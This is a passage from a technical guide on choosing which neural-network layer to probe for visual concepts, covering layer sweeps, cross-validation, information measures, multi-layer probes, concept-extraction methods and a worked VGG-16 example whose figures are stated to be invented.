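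The sweep can also be repeated with different images to check whether the same layer performs best each time. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues averaged all their results over five repetitions, each with new training, validation and test sets. If the best layer changes between repetitions, it is more honest to report a range of layers.

With very few images, three separate sets may be too small to be useful. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on probing, suggests cross-validation as one remedy for overfitting. A sweep needs two levels of cross-validation. The researcher divides the images into five parts, sets one aside, chooses a layer using only the other four, and tests it on the part set aside. The researcher repeats this for each part and averages the five test results. Because the five rounds may select different layers, the average measures how well the whole procedure works, not how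 readable the concept is at any one layer.

The result also depends on the validation images. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to tell objects from their background and chose the layer with the lowest validation loss. On natural photographs, even early layers did better than chance. On artificial images designed to test particular cues, probes at the early layers fell to about chance, which suggests that they had relied on features that merely tend to accompany objects in photographs. For some of the artificial images, layers after the chosen one responded more strongly to the cue. A researcher who plans to use a probe on unusual images should therefore include such images in the validation set.

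### Choosing a layer without training every probe

In *Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose a method that automatically picks the layer based on how informative and how regular each layer's representations are with respect to the concept. They validated the method on several networks and datasets.

Both criteria are needed. In a plain network like VGG-16, information about a concept can't increase from layer to layer, so a perfect measure of information alone would never rank a later layer above an earlier one. The second criterion favours layers where the information is in a simpler form. For a new network, it would still be worth probing every layer for a few concepts to check that the automatic choice comes close to the best one.

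Mathieu d'Aquin proposed a different measure in 2023, based on self-organizing maps. Such a map is a grid of cells, each with a vector as long as the layer's activations. During training, the cell whose vector is closest to an image's activations moves closer still, and so do its neighbours. Images with similar activations end up in the same cell or in nearby ones. The researcher then compares where the concept's images fall with where all the images fall:

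D = Σ q(u) log₂ (q(u) / p(u))

Here q(u) is the share of the concept's images in cell u, and p(u) is the share of all images in that cell. D is the relative entropy, which is 0 if the concept's images are spread over the map in the same way as all the others. Suppose that 10% of all images show stripes. If striped images make up half of every cell they appear in, D is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. If they are the only images in those cells, D is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

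The measure doesn't require a straight boundary between striped and other images, so it can detect a concept that occupies several separate areas of the map. However, it is unreliable for small image sets. On a map with 400 equally full cells, any 100 images, even random ones, score at least 2 bits because they can occupy at most a quarter of the cells. A fair comparison between layers would therefore use maps of the same size and subtract the score of random image sets.

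### Using several layers at once

A researcher doesn't always have to choose a single layer. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that the most relevant layer depends on the task and argues for probes that can use all layers, even across several networks.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared a probe of this kind with four that each used a single layer. The multi-layer probe is a small neural network with ten hidden neurons and a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. A selection procedure goes through the layers and keeps the units with the largest weights. With the most training data, this probe was significantly more accurate than the other four in seven of the eight networks. Access to several layers probably helped, but the penalty may have too, since a linear probe with a different penalty also did better than average.

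*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) combines whole layers, adding them one at a time. At each step, the method selects the layer that best explains what the layers already chosen leave unexplained, while also favouring activations that make for stable probes. A layer that only repeats what an earlier choice contains is unlikely to be selected, even if it would do well in a sweep.

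Combining layers can also help to locate concepts. In *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe and speed up ECLAD, a method that finds concepts without labels. ECLAD enlarges the feature maps of several layers to the size of the image and stacks them, so that each pixel has a vector of values from all these layers. It then clusters pixels with similar vectors. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and its pixels show where the concept appears.

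If ECLAD uses the last convolutional layer of each block in VGG-16, each pixel's vector has 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 + 512 = 1,472 entries. A 224×224 image therefore takes about 74 million numbers, or 295 megabytes, so ECLAD forms the clusters from small batches of images.

The researcher still has to decide which layers to include. In this example, 1,024 of the 1,472 entries come from the last two blocks, so those blocks may dominate the clusters unless the researcher rescales the values. ECLAD also doesn't identify which layer represents a concept best.

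Posada-Moreno and colleagues applied the method to networks that inspect textiles, carbon-fibre parts and solar modules. The concepts it found matched the visual cues human experts would use. The team also replaced ECLAD's measure of a concept's importance, which required a separate run of the network for every combination of concept and class. With ten concepts and three classes, that meant 30 runs per image, whereas the new measure needs one.

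*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* keeps the layers separate and measures the links between them. It builds a diagram for one class in three steps:

1. Starting at the last selected layer, divide each photograph of the class into segments with similar activations. At each earlier layer, divide these segments further using that layer's own activations.
2. Run each segment through the network with everything around it blanked out, average its feature maps, and cluster the results separately for each layer. Each cluster is a concept.
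3. Train a CAV for each concept in an earlier layer and measure how much that concept contributes to each concept in a later layer. This is a form of TCAV in which a later concept takes the place of the class score.

An earlier method, *CRAFT*, also breaks concepts from late layers into simpler ones from earlier layers, but it doesn't measure how much each simpler concept contributes.

For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, the VCC diagram has separate concepts for wheels and asphalt at conv4_1. At conv4_2, both contribute to a concept that looks like a wheel on the road. At the last convolutional layer, one concept covers the trucks and another covers background such as trees, people and the car being towed. A researcher interested in wheels alone could therefore start at conv4_1, before the network combines them with the road.

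This is a single example, and the exact layer is uncertain because the method places every conv4_1 segment within a segment from the next selected layer. Later layers may therefore have helped to outline the wheel.

### Where a concept forms

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) argue that the most accurate layer in a sweep may only carry forward a concept that formed earlier, rather than compute it. They study language models, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a ResNet. They choose the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most from the layer before, instead of the layer with the highest accuracy.

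Suppose that probes at six successive ResNet blocks have accuracies of 56, 59, 80, 83, 85 and 86%. A sweep would choose the sixth block. But accuracy rises most at the third, which suggests that this block computes most of the information the probes use and that the later blocks mainly preserve it.

Palit and colleagues tested four concepts in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The steepest rise for toxic language came at layer 22 in Gemma and layer 14 in Llama. For truthfulness, it came at layer 14 in Gemma and layer 1 in Llama. The Llama result for truthfulness is doubtful, because the average score there was only 0.11 and removing the internal features that specifically supported the probe barely changed it.

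The criterion also has general weaknesses. A rise is the difference between two measurements, so chance affects it more than either measurement alone. The average probe score can also increase just because activations get larger with depth, so accuracy or log loss on new images is a safer basis for comparison. And if a researcher probes only the last layer of each stage, they can use a steep rise to trace the concept's origin to a stage, but not to a particular layer within it.

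*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) questions whether a concept forms at any single layer. It found that concepts in language models emerge gradually over a continuous range of layers. In a blog post, *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, Henry adds that the curves for 34 models often had several peaks. Removing the concept had an effect in at least 93% of trials even in some ranges where the curve rose only slightly, which the steepest-rise criterion would miss.

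It is unclear whether anyone has tested the steepest-rise criterion on convolutional networks with skip connections. A researcher could test it simply by removing what one block adds, so that the block's output equals its input (y = x), and measuring how much worse a probe at a later layer performs. If a concept forms at the third block, removing that block's contribution should harm the later probe much more than removing the fifth's. The researcher would have to repeat this for concepts that form elsewhere, because some blocks may be important for every concept.

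### Choosing a layer by its effect on the output

A sweep measures whether a concept is readable, but a different layer may be better for finding out whether the network uses it. In Palit and colleagues' experiments on toxic language in Gemma, for example, removing features that supported the probe but not the model's choice of the next word lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features that supported only the next word changed that word every time, but the toxicity score barely changed.

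Some researchers still use probe accuracy to choose which layer to intervene on. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) alters a language model's activations to improve its reasoning. It chooses the layer where a linear probe best separates reasoning steps that make progress from those that don't. The paper reports that this choice agreed with the intervention results well enough to make testing every layer unnecessary.

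*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* chose a layer by pushing activations along a concept's direction and measuring the effect. The researchers selected layer 9, which offered the best balance between a strong effect and little harm to the network's performance. This method takes more work than a sweep, but it is better for studying how a network uses a concept, because it doesn't assume that the layer where the concept is easiest to read is also the one where it has the most influence.

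### A worked choice on VGG-16

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher wants to study three concepts in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet: a yellow colour cast over the whole photograph, stripes about 10 pixels wide, and wheels about 120 pixels across. The probes use averaged feature maps in the convolutional layers and all neurons in the fully connected ones. For comparison, another probe uses only the average red, green and blue values of the raw image. Each concept has 200 validation images, half of which show the concept.

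| Layer | Colour cast | Stripes | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw image | 93% | 52% | 51% |
| conv1_2 | 96% | 61% | 54% |
| conv2_2 | 96% | 74% | 58% |
| conv3_3 | 95% | 88% | 67% |
| conv4_3 | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| conv5_3 | 84% | 91% | 91% |
| fc6 | 79% | 87% | 93% |
| fc7 | 74% | 83% | 92% |

At accuracies around 90%, chance typically shifts each figure by about 2 points, so many of the differences between neighbouring layers mean little. The researcher might make these choices:

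| Concept | Is it encoded? | Where is it? | Is it used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour cast | conv1_2 | no choice needed | edited photographs |
| Stripes | conv4_3 | conv3_3 | TCAV at conv3_3, conv4_3 and conv5_3 |
| Wheel | fc6 | conv5_3 | TCAV at conv5_3 and fc6, and photographs with covered wheels |

To show that a concept is encoded, the researcher picks the layer with the highest validation accuracy and reports its accuracy on the test images. For the colour cast, conv1_2 and conv2_2 are tied, and the earlier one is the simpler choice. A probe on the raw image is almost as accurate, so the result is little evidence of what the network has learned. For the wheel, fc6 beats conv5_3 by a margin that could be due to chance. Accuracy for the wheel rises most between conv3_3 and conv4_3, so a researcher who wants to know where the concept forms should also probe conv4_1 and conv4_2.

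Locating a concept within an image requires a layer with a spatial grid, which rules out fc6 and fc7. A colour cast covers the whole image, so there is nothing to locate. For stripes, conv3_3 is slightly less accurate than conv4_3, but its grid is twice as fine in each direction and its receptive field is wide enough for two or three stripes. Locating a wheel requires the wider receptive fields of the fifth block. If the researcher has images with outlined stripes and wheels, comparing the outlines with concept maps from several layers would be better than relying on grid size.

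The easiest way to test whether the network uses the colour cast is to remove the cast from the photographs and see whether the class scores change, which doesn't require choosing a layer. Stripes are harder to remove cleanly, so the researcher computes TCAV scores at three layers and reports any disagreement. Fc7 is unsuitable for this because it is the penultimate layer, where the score for each CAV can only be 0 or 1. For wheels, the researcher can compare the TCAV scores with a direct test, covering the wheels in some photographs and an equally large area of the background in others. If the score for "sports car" falls much further when the wheels are covered, the network probably relies on them, regardless of which layer gave the most accurate probe.
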